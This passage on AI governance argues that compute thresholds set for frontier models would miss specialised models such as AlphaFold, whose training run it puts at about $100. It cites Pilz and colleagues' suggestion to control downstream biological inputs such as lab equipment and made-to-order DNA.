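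A compute threshold set for frontier models would miss specialised models. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, at about 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold. At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, that training run would cost about $100. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon, and they suggest controls on what that person would need next, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA.
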